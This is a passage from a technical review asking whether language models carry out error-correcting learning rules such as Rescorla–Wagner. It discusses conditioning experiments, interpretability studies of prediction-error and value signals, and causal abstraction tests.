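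Some of the Rescorla–Wagner model's failures bear directly on the six procedures. In the equation, extinction reduces a cue's strength to zero and leaves no record of the original learning. But in animals, an extinguished response often comes back after a delay, or when the animal returns to the place where it first learned (renewal), so the original association must have survived in some form. A softmax network that shows strong renewal is in this respect more like a rat, and less like the Rescorla–Wagner model, than DeltaNet is. So evidence that a language model behaves like an animal is not necessarily evidence that it follows the equation.

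The equation also fails with safety signals. If a cue with a strength of $-0.5$ appears alone, with no outcome, the error is positive: $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$. The equation therefore predicts that the cue will lose its power to signal safety. Cheryl Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla tested this in 1974 and found that the cue kept that power.

Even blocking, despite its fame, does not always replicate. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 rodent experiments that all failed to produce it. They accept that blocking is real but think it depends heavily on the details of the procedure. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that theorists already knew one detail that matters, whether the two cues belong to the same sense. Two sounds may blend into something new, whereas a sound and a light stay separate and their strengths can add. *Failures to replicate blocking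 are surprising and informative* notes that this explanation applies to 10 of the 15 experiments, which leaves five failures to explain. Similarly, blocking weakened in Qiao's networks when the joint key was not the sum of its parts. It also weakened when Qiao made the cues more alike, with the summation score falling from 0.259 to 0.170.

Overshadowing is no more reliable. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments with thirsty rats in which it weakened with longer training, longer cues, or less time between trials. The equation predicts that overshadowing persists with longer training, because neither of two cues that share an outcome reaches the strength it would have alone. A single failure to find blocking in a language model would therefore be weak evidence against error correction. The experimenter would first have to show that the model treats the two cues as separate.

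Theories also disagree about when cues compete. The textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* presents comparator models as an alternative to the Rescorla–Wagner model. In these models, the rat in Kamin's experiment learns about the light perfectly well. At the test, it compares the light with the noise and responds weakly because the noise is the better predictor. This alternative is especially relevant to language models because they can still attend to every trial when they answer.

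The two accounts make different predictions when A− trials follow the blocking procedure. The equation leaves B at 0.03, because B is absent on those trials. In a comparator model, B should recover, because A, the cue it competes with, is now weak. Aaron Blaisdell, Lisa Gunther and Ralph Miller reported this recovery in rats in 1999. Exact least squares also predicts it, with B rising from 0 to 0.50 after eight A− trials.

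### Reasoning, or remembering the textbook

In *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009), Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that all human conditioning, including blocking, depends on forming beliefs and reasoning from them, with no separate system that strengthens links automatically. One of their arguments is that people who can't say which cue went with which outcome usually show no learning. Another is that instructions work immediately, so a person who is told that the shocks are over stops fearing the tone without any extinction trials.

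They also pointed to experiments on whether effects add up. In the shrimp example, people can infer that peaches are harmless only if two harmful foods would have caused a worse rash than one. Lovibond and colleagues found in 2003 that blocking was stronger in people who had first seen two causes produce a bigger effect than one. According to the basic equation, earlier trials with other foods shouldn't affect blocking.

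Mark Haselgrove replied in 2010 that the earlier trials can matter if the foods share features, because the shared features carry some strength from those trials into the later ones. Another reply is that blocking occurs in molluscs, which are unlikely to reason about causes. In a 1985 experiment by Pierre Perruchet, a puff of air followed a tone at random on half the trials. After several puffs in a row, people thought another puff was less likely, but they blinked more at the tone. This is hard to explain by reasoning alone, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a run of puffs might make people blink more at anything.

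Blocking in a language model would raise the same question and be harder to interpret, because the model's training data almost certainly includes many descriptions of Kamin's experiment and of studies in which people judge which foods cause an allergy. Given a prompt about shrimp and peaches, the model might match it to these descriptions and give the textbook answer, without reasoning about causes or correcting any error.

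### A blocking experiment for a pretrained model

A usable experiment would disguise the procedure, for example as an unexplained log file that doesn't mention causes, patients or learning. Each line of the prompt could have one or two invented words followed by a colour. Cues A and B are followed by teal, and other invented words by ochre, so that the model can't succeed by always answering teal. The last line has only B, and the researcher measures the probability the model assigns to teal before it writes anything. Repeating this with several hundred random choices of words would average out any associations the words already have.

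The order of the lines is the most informative thing to vary. Eight A+ lines and eight AB+ lines can come in three orders, and each order has its own control prompt, in which an unrelated word replaces A on the eight lines where A appears alone. B's lines are then in the same positions in both prompts, so a preference for recent text can't explain a difference between them. The rules predict that B will be weaker than in the control prompt by these amounts:

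| Order of the lines | Error correction | Exact least squares | Co-occurrence or softmax averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ first, then AB+ | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A+ and AB+ alternating | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AB+ first, then A+ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A language model's probability of teal isn't $V$, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Error correction predicts a large drop in the first order, a slightly smaller one in the second and none in the third. Least squares predicts the same drop in every order. Reasoning from the whole list should also produce a drop in every order, since the sixteen facts support the same conclusion however they are arranged. If a language model showed blocking only when the A+ lines came first, it would be difficult to explain the result by reasoning or by textbook recall, because textbooks describe backward blocking too.

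The researcher should fix these predictions, along with the learning rate or a range of rates, before running the experiment. The simulator by Fixman and colleagues can compute what the Rescorla–Wagner model and several attention-based theories predict for a design written in letters. Adding a condition with a single AB+ line would separate the equation from Mackintosh's original 1975 theory, in which animals stop attending to B only after B has proved redundant. That theory predicts no blocking after one AB+ line, whereas the equation already gives B a strength of 0.017, against 0.30 in the control.

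The log-file experiment should also include a new word at the end of some prompts, to measure how much the model favours teal regardless of the cue. Qiao needed a similar control. A two-layer DeltaNet network at first seemed to recover 8% of an extinguished response after a delay. The recovery almost vanished once Qiao tested only at positions used in training and subtracted the network's response to a cue that was absent from training, because that response had also drifted.

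A separate version could test for causal reasoning by replacing the colours with numbers. In half the prompts, early lines would show two other words that each go with 10 and together go with 20. In the other half, the two words together would still go with 10. The A+ and AB+ lines that follow would end in 10 in both halves. The first kind of prompt would let a reasoner conclude that B contributes nothing, but the second would not. The basic equation predicts the same blocking in both. Haselgrove's objection would be much weaker if the invented words shared no letters or tokens.

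## Signals of prediction and error found inside language models

A language model could pass every blocking test in several different ways. With open models, researchers can record the activity in every layer, change it and observe the effect. Several groups have used this access to look for values, prediction errors and other parts of a learning rule. The best evidence of an error signal comes from a game in which a language model earns points, and that evidence supports a related rule over the Rescorla–Wagner rule itself.

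### A game with two moves

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, play a game of 30 short episodes. In each episode, the model first goes left or right, which leads to an apple or an orange but earns no points. It then goes left or right again and gets points, such as 6 or 9. The prompt describes all the earlier episodes in plain sentences. In 100 games, each beginning with seven episodes of random moves, Llama 3 70B often found the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored at about chance.

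The unpaid first move helps to tell two learning rules apart. A temporal-difference error counts the value expected later as well as the points just received:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of making move *a* in situation *s*, $r$ is the number of points received, and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future points count. After each move, the rule adds a learning rate times $\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$.

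With $\gamma$ at zero, the error is $r - Q(s,a)$, and Demircan and colleagues note that researchers of animal learning call this version the Rescorla–Wagner model. If all values start at zero, this model never learns which fruit to head for, because the first move earns nothing and its value stays at zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a player that already gives a value of 9 points to going right once at the apple gets an error of 0.99 × 9, or about 8.9, on its next move towards the apple. This error raises the value of that first move.

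The temporal-difference model fitted Llama's choices better than the version with $\gamma$ set to zero, with a negative log-likelihood of 2729 against 2864 (lower is better). If these totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, the two models gave the actual choices average probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance, but neither predicts individual choices well.

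A third model, in which Llama repeats the moves it has made most often in each situation, scored 5745, worse than guessing. If the strength of the tendency to repeat had been adjustable, setting it to zero would have matched guessing, so it was probably fixed. A weaker tendency could still be part of the explanation, as it could in the slot-machine studies. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the temporal-difference model.

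They didn't test a simpler strategy, finding the earlier episode with the most points and copying both of its moves. In the basic game, the same moves always earn the same points, so this strategy works perfectly once the best route is in the prompt. It requires no error signal, and attention is well suited to looking up earlier parts of the prompt.

### One feature out of many thousands

The case for an error signal therefore depends on what Demircan and colleagues found inside Llama. Each layer represents a token with 8,192 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these responses, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activity from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one for each layer, on activity from this game and from two variants in which the points or the routes changed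 partway through.

They then compared each feature's activity with the errors of their temporal-difference model. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so the errors account for about a third of that feature's variance.

The feature's correlation with the error does not by itself show that it represents the error, because a feature that followed only the recent points could correlate just as well. If points and predictions varied independently and by the same amount, the points alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with the difference between them. Some evidence against that explanation comes from example games where the routes changed. In those games, the feature jumped when Llama reached an unexpected fruit, before it had earned any points there.

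The error in this comparison was also an average over the last four moves. Demircan and colleagues chose four because it fit both Llama's choices and its activity well. In their other two tasks, they averaged over the whole history, reasoning that a transformer can easily combine information from many past episodes. But the Rescorla–Wagner model revises its strengths after each trial using only that trial's error, so a signal averaged over many trials would suggest a different procedure.

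To test whether Llama used the error feature, they set it to zero in layer 34 before each choice. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices fitted the temporal-difference model less well. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer to zero did not worsen the fit. When they held the error feature at −10, features in later layers matched the temporal-difference model's values and errors less closely.

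Changing one feature changed the choices, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. But the control is fairly weak, because a feature unrelated to the error may have little to do with the game at all. Switching off a feature that tracks recent points would probably hurt performance too.

### The same search in two other tasks

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 simple reinforcement learning programs as they learned to cross a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal earned one point, and every other move lost one. Llama's predictions were better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so Llama was using the rewards as well as the pattern of moves.

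Some features in the later layers had correlations of at least 0.75 with the programs' errors. Switching off four of them made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off four unrelated features from the same layers had little effect. However, these errors were the programs' own, and a feature that tracked how well a program was doing could help Llama predict that program's next move even if Llama did not itself learn by correcting errors.

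The remaining task had no rewards. The prompt was a long list of words such as "cake" and "horse", generated by a random walk between 15 words in three groups. Each word could lead to four others, so even a perfect learner could predict only 25% of the next words. Llama predicted 24.3%. After Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature in layer 64, the one that best matched the temporal-difference error, Llama predicted 18.9%. Guessing at random among the 15 words would get about 6.7% right, so Llama kept roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing.

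For this task, temporal-difference learning builds a table of which words are likely to appear soon after each word, not only immediately after it. Llama's features matched this table better than counts of how often each word directly followed another (correlations of 0.62 versus 0.49). They also matched the table's errors much better than the surprise calculated from the counts (0.60 versus 0.18).

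However, anyone with the counts can calculate the table directly, without correcting any errors. The formula for the error also includes a term that equals one for the current word, so a feature that only identified the word might correlate with the error to some extent. The match is better evidence of how Llama represents the groups of words than of how it learned them.

### Replications, criticism and a proof

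Demircan and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They list several limits. They trained the autoencoders separately for each task, so a feature from one task can't be used to look for errors in another task. They don't know which attention heads or other components compute the signal, and Llama matches the temporal-difference model imperfectly. They also call for replications in other language models. The closest studies since then use other models but define values and errors differently.

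Another problem is that standard sparse autoencoders assume that the concepts at each point in a text are independent of those at earlier points, as *Priors in time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows. This assumption doesn't fit a learning rule, in which each value depends on the one before it. In the paper's experiment on a similar task, with a random graph of familiar words, sparse autoencoders recovered the graph's structure only partly, while a method that used earlier text to predict the current activity recovered it clearly. An autoencoder could therefore break one error signal into fragments, which might help explain why later layers soon matched the error again after the intervention in layer 64.

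Attention layers can at least carry out this kind of learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof by Jiuqi Wang and others that, with suitable weights, each layer performs one temporal-difference update:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here $w_l$ is the estimate at layer *l*, $\phi_i$ describes the situation at step *i*, and $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows. If $\gamma$ is zero and $\phi_i$ has a one for each cue present, then $w_l^\top \phi_i$ is $\Sigma V$, and the layer applies the Rescorla–Wagner update to every trial at once.

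So temporal-difference learning can include the summed error that produces blocking. But the models that Demircan and colleagues fitted to the game stored a separate value for each move, as in the slot-machine studies, so the fit is not evidence of a summed error.

### Expecting success

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a cue's value rises as the error falls, so a signal that stays high when success is likely could represent $V$ rather than the error.

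Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a signal of this kind in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user answers +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule and subtracted Qwen's average activity before the text that satisfied the rule, such as the dash, from its average activity after it. The resulting direction separated the same two parts of paragraphs for 25 rules that had not been used to compute it, with a score above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

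The user gives no feedback between the two parts of the paragraph, so this signal can't be a reaction to a surprising +1. When Jiang and colleagues pushed Qwen's activity along the direction during unrelated maths problems, Qwen backtracked to correct itself less often and said more often that its answer would be correct. Pushing the other way had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that Qwen uses an estimate of how well it is doing. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the estimate rises after each +1 by a fraction of the remaining error, which is what the Rescorla–Wagner model would add.

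### "Dopamine neurons" in a model solving maths problems

In the brain, some dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used the name "dopamine neurons" for units in language models that carry information about a different kind of error. They also looked for "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will solve a problem.

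To find the value neurons, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict success from the activity in one layer. They then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights and found that less than 1% of the units predicted success about as well as the full set. Predictions made before the model starts its answer were modestly accurate, averaging 0.67 on the same scale across four models and two sets of problems, compared with 0.62 for question length alone.

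The interventions had dramatic effects. In Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at about 75%. In layer 2, the effect also differed between reasoning and recalling facts:

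| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activity, and setting those to zero could damage the network regardless of what they represent. The contrast in the table could also arise because small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution than in a short factual answer.

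To define the error, the researchers divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model continue many times from the end of each one. If 40% of the continuations started before a paragraph reach the right answer, and 80% of those started after it do, that paragraph has an error of about +0.4. They trained another probe to predict this number from the model's activity, using only paragraphs with errors above +0.3 or below −0.3, and called the most important units dopamine neurons. In one example, a unit peaked at a key step in the solution, and in another it dipped where the reasoning went wrong.

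These errors differ from the Rescorla–Wagner error in where the prediction and the outcome come from. In Kamin's experiment, the rat makes the prediction, the shock is the outcome, and the difference changes what the rat has learned about the cues. Here the researchers calculate both numbers by running the model repeatedly, and a paragraph the model wrote changes the chance of success. The model's activity may contain information about whether the paragraph was a good step even if the network never subtracts one prediction from another or uses the result to revise anything.

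Xu and colleagues found that zeroing value neurons in earlier layers stopped the dopamine neurons from predicting the error, but that intervention also ruins much of the model's reasoning. They did not switch off the dopamine neurons themselves. When software used the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy across three models rose to 72.3%, from 66.1% with random choices. So the information is useful, although this experiment shows only that the software can use it.

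### Information that the network may not use

Zhou and colleagues' work on reused sentence structures concerns something closer to an error about the contents of a prompt. English has two ways to describe giving, "gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child", and verbs differ in which one they usually take.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the error by taking the verb's usual preference for the "to" structure and subtracting one if the sentence had that structure, or zero if it didn't. When a sentence has the "to" structure, the error is −0.8 for a verb that takes "to" 20% of the time and −0.2 for a verb that takes it 80% of the time. Under an error-correcting rule, the sentence with the first verb should therefore have a larger effect on what the model expects next.

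Researchers recorded activity from Llama-2-13B at the verb of a sentence that followed several examples, averaged it into a vector, and added that vector to the model's activity on a new sentence without any examples. This made the model favour the structure used in the examples. However, vectors from verbs that already favoured "to" shifted the model further towards "to", the reverse of what error correction would predict. When the researchers edited the part of the vector that corresponded to the error, the model's preferences did shift by graded amounts, as error correction would predict. This worked only from layer 15 onwards.

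Zhou and colleagues caution that a different way of extracting the vectors might capture more of the error-driven learning. They also point out that sentence structure dominates their error variable. If verb preferences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half the sentences had each structure, structure alone would correlate with the error at 0.87, ignoring the sign. Even a strong match with this kind of error is therefore weak evidence that the network has compared the structure with a prediction based on the verb.

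### A Bayesian equation that predicts an intervention

A simple equation can also be useful inside a network without describing each step. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about whether it would say certain statements, preceded by up to 128 examples answered as a particular kind of person would, such as a narcissist. They also added a steering vector, which moves the model's activity towards that kind of answer. Their equation predicts the probability *p* of an answer in character from the number of examples, *N*, and the strength of the vector, *m*:

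$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + cN^{k} + am$$

In Bayesian terms, $b$ is the model's initial belief, the vector changes that belief, and the examples add evidence. The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ to the model's average answers.

The equation predicts how examples and steering trade off. Suppose $b$ is −6, $c$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach a probability of one half, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering with $am = 2$ reduces this to 16 examples, and steering equally strongly in the other direction raises it to 64. In the real data, the predicted and observed numbers of examples correlated at 0.97. The equation also predicted the answers at steering strengths the researchers had left out when fitting it.

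This is a harder test than any applied to the mixed-prompt equation, because it involves changing the network's activity. But it doesn't show that Llama does Bayesian updating. Llama converts scores into probabilities at the end. If the later layers pass the vector on roughly linearly, adding it will shift the score by a constant amount however the network used the examples, so a network that kept a running strength could in principle pass the same test.

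Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the network makes these updates. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The equation also fits averages better than the raw data, so behavior on individual prompts may be less smooth.

Their S-shaped curves conflict with the rule fitted to mixed prompts. Under that rule, the first example should change the probability the most, but here the first few examples changed it only slightly.

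### Pairs that move together and apart

Other changes in a language model's activity fit a different theory of association. Kolling and colleagues measured how well language models learned repeated pairs of tokens and how similar the two tokens' vectors were in the last layer. They chose pairs that began at 17 levels of similarity, from almost unrelated to nearly identical.

While accuracy was rising, dissimilar pairs became more alike. Once accuracy had levelled off, pairs that started out moderately similar were less alike than at the start. The least similar pairs were still more alike than at the start, and the most similar pairs had hardly changed. This U-shaped pattern matches the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis, a neuroscience theory that moderately overlapping memories become less alike, while others stay the same or become more alike.

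The Rescorla–Wagner model makes no prediction about similarity, so the pattern doesn't directly contradict it. The timing is harder to reconcile with the model, because under its equation little should change once the outcome is well predicted, yet these representations kept changing after accuracy levelled off. But the probability of the right token might still have been rising, which accuracy alone wouldn't show.

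The U shape also depends on which pairs the researchers sample. Pairs that were more crowded, meaning more similar to other possible pairs in the vocabulary, moved apart more. When the researchers balanced the sample for crowding, highly similar pairs also moved apart unless crowding was low. Averaging over different levels of crowding had partly hidden this.

Some of the movement may have a simpler explanation. When a prompt alternates between two tokens, the last layer has to predict each token after the other. Learning the sequence could make the two vectors more or less similar, depending on whether they started below or above the similarity these predictions require. Kolling and colleagues did not alter the vectors, so it isn't clear whether the changes help the model remember the pair or are a side effect of remembering it.

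### Attention heads that pass on a cue

The last study, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), found no error signal, but it may be the most relevant to prompts containing misleading text. It examined multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a cue towards a wrong option. The cue could be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a made-up earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or the same question shown earlier with a wrong answer.

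Researchers replaced each attention head's output at the end of the prompt with its output when the cue was absent. They ranked the heads by how many wrong answers this corrected, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together. This restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of held-out cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. In two of the models, when the heads were chosen without using one type of cue, replacing their outputs still corrected 60% to 98% of the mistakes caused by that type.

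Gupta and colleagues call some of these heads readers because they mostly attend to the letter of the suggested option. They call others writers because replacing their output corrects many answers, even though these heads mostly attend elsewhere. Readers may pick up the cue and writers may pass it on to the answer. The researchers tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effects of random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads, and the circuit had only a modest role in free-form answers.

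A cue can have this effect without any prediction error. Only one cue, the question shown earlier with a wrong answer, comes with an outcome that could be better or worse than expected. Attention to the cue also changes the answer by graded amounts. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues cut attention to "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal level, which removed 75% of the wrong answers the cue had added. When the cue pointed to the correct option, the same cut removed 76% of the accuracy the cue had added.

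Gemma-2-2b can follow a cue even when the user warns that it is probably wrong. When the user began by saying "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", the model chose the suggested option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the cue.

### Back to the mixed prompts

None of these studies tests the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues proposed for the mixed-prompt curve, because none gave a model twenty passages with different shares of bad text. Demircan and colleagues provide the best support for a related claim, that a large language model can carry something like a prediction error and use it to choose. But the points in their game provided an outcome, which the mixed prompts lack. Counting future points also improved the fit.

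Model size is another reason not to generalize the result. Demircan and colleagues looked inside only the 70B version of Llama 3 because the 8B version couldn't learn the game. But the steep early drop in response quality was clear in small models such as Phi-2. If the drop depended on the error signal found in the larger Llama, small models would need that signal too, and there is no evidence yet that they have it.

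The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues found are a more plausible starting point, because they were found in fairly small models and connect misleading text to wrong answers. But their prompts usually had one cue, so the results don't show how the effect grows as cues accumulate. An averaging account predicts that if bad passages get five times the weight of good ones, one bad passage among twenty supplies 21% of the answer. Cutting attention to the bad passages to a fifth of its level, and rescaling the weights so they still add up to one, should reduce this to 5% and make the effect grow in a straight line as bad passages replace good ones.

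## How to test whether a network computes the rule

When Demircan and colleagues switched off an error feature in Llama, its score fell. This shows that Llama's performance depended on the feature, but not how Llama used it. The Rescorla–Wagner equation allows a stricter test. If a network computes the equation, writing a particular wrong number into its activity should produce a particular wrong answer, which a researcher can calculate beforehand. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests.

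### The definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats computing a rule as a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a function that gives its value from the values of others. A language model is a causal model with a variable for every unit at every token. The Rescorla–Wagner equation is a far smaller one, whose variables are the strength of each cue, the sum of those strengths, the error and the answer.

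Two functions connect the network $\mathcal{L}$ to the simple model $\mathcal{H}$. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into values for the simple model's variables, and $\omega$ translates an edit of the network into an edit of the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every edit $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

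To test whether a network computes the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a researcher edits the network, runs it and translates the result into the equation's terms. The researcher also translates the edit itself, makes it in the equation and calculates the result. The two results must match. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement is much the same condition, stated in words.

In the strict version, each variable of the simple model has its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. The scrambled network that stored only the sum and difference of two strengths would fail, because both of its units depend on both strengths. Researchers therefore usually let $\tau$ change the coordinates first, typically by a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects either both match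 or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm by sorting the network's units into groups, but they found it after rotating the activity of a layer.

### Swapping a prediction between prompts

Researchers can't try every possible edit, so they usually use an interchange intervention, which copies activity from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the base). *PLOT* (2026) describes this as a pair of matching swaps, one in the network and one in the simple model.

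To look for the summed prediction $\Sigma V$, a researcher could use two prompts of nine lines. The base prompt has six lines about other foods, two in which the patient eats shrimp and gets a rash, and a last line in which the patient eats shrimp and peaches and gets a rash. The source prompt has eight lines with shrimp and a rash, followed by the same last line. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and record the activity that supposedly carries $\Sigma V$ on the last line, just before the word "rash".
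2. Run the base prompt, and at the same point replace that activity with the recorded activity. Leave everything else alone.
3. Let the network finish, and ask whether peaches alone will cause a rash. Ask about shrimp in a separate run.
4. Make the same swap in the equation and compare the answers.

With $\alpha\beta$ at 0.3, the equation gives these values:

| Run | $\Sigma V$ before the outcome | Error | Peaches afterwards | Shrimp afterwards |
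| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base prompt | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.147 | 0.657 |
| Source prompt | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.960 |
| Base prompt with the source's $\Sigma V$ | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.527 |

The value for shrimp is the most informative. If the copied activity were the stored strength of shrimp, the swap would raise that strength too, and shrimp would end at 0.960. If the network didn't use the activity, peaches would stay at 0.147 and shrimp at 0.657. Neither prompt gives 0.017 for peaches and 0.527 for shrimp without the swap, so a network couldn't produce this pair just by repeating the source prompt's answers.

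A language model outputs the probability of a rash, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule computes an associative strength. The researcher would first have to run many unedited prompts to learn which probability corresponds to which strength, then use the same conversion for the edited runs. If the conversion were refitted after the edited runs, almost any result could be made to fit the rule.

Geiger and colleagues score a set of swaps by interchange intervention accuracy, the share in which the network and the simple model give the same answer. That score would be useless here with yes-or-no answers, because the strength of peaches is far below a half with or without the swap. If the conversion is roughly even, the answer is "no" both times, and a swap that did nothing would count as a success. A better test would compare probabilities and count only swaps that should make a difference according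 to the equation.

### Decodable or used

Before swapping any activity, the researcher has to find the activity that might represent $V$. One way is to train a probe to predict $V$ from the network's vectors, but a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use $V$. For example, a network might only count the lines that mention shrimp. Over counts from zero to eight, the count has a correlation of 0.93 with $V$, so a probe could predict $V$ fairly well from the count alone.

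The summed prediction is even easier to find by accident, because a language model always predicts the next token. Just before the word "rash", its activity must contain information about how likely "rash" is. A probe should therefore find something like $\Sigma V$ in any competent language model, whether or not the model later compares the prediction with the word that follows.

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able to be wrong about the property. Decoding tests only the first condition. The swap in the table tests the other two together, because it makes the network's activity wrongly indicate that a rash was almost certain, and the network should then learn too little about peaches.

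A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, so other parts may compensate when a researcher disturbs one. If a language model holds several copies of $\Sigma V$, changing one may do little, so the researcher would need to change the candidates in several layers at once before rejecting the hypothesis.

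### Several algorithms for the same answers

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks can solve the same task differently, using modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. Some small networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Others turned each number into a point on a circle and worked out the answer from the midpoint between the two points. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which method it used, and networks often ran several imperfect copies of the midpoint method in parallel.

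*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. So whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. A network that tallies outcomes and one that corrects errors with a shrinking learning rate also share a description, since they always reach the same estimate. But the dispute about language models is over whether they compute the error, so the simple model has to include the error as a variable, and at least some of the swaps have to change it.

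Testing with interventions doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that could do the task alone, and could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also tested two specific algorithms and found that both could be matched to the network's activity with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

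The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models. They also suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but the question here is whether a network uses this equation and not some other rule. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. That result concerns training, but testing one explanation on several procedures should also rule out some alternatives. The same activity, translated in the same way, should act as $\Sigma V$ in blocking, overshadowing and extinction.

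### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Researchers often swap activity along one direction in a layer instead of swapping whole units. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a swap can create an effect the network doesn't normally have.

Suppose a unit *d* always equals $\Sigma V$, but no later layer uses it. Another unit, *u*, is zero on every ordinary prompt, but later layers would respond if it weren't. A search for a direction that changes the answer might choose the diagonal between *d* and *u*. In the shrimp example, *d* is 0.510 in the base prompt and 0.942 in the source. Swapping along the diagonal adds half the difference, 0.216, to both units. The answer changes because *u* is no longer zero, but it looks as if the network had been using *d*.

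Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Whoever is right about the definition, researchers can easily check the result by swapping *d* and *u* separately. Neither swap changes the output here, because no later layer uses *d* and *u* is zero in both prompts. If only the combination works, the researcher should be suspicious. In a real network these would be parts of a direction, not single units, but the researcher can still separate the part that affects later layers from the part that doesn't. It also helps to check whether the edited activity lies outside the range that ordinary prompts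 produce, as *u* does here.

### Translations that can fit anything

A more basic objection is that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires $\tau$ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

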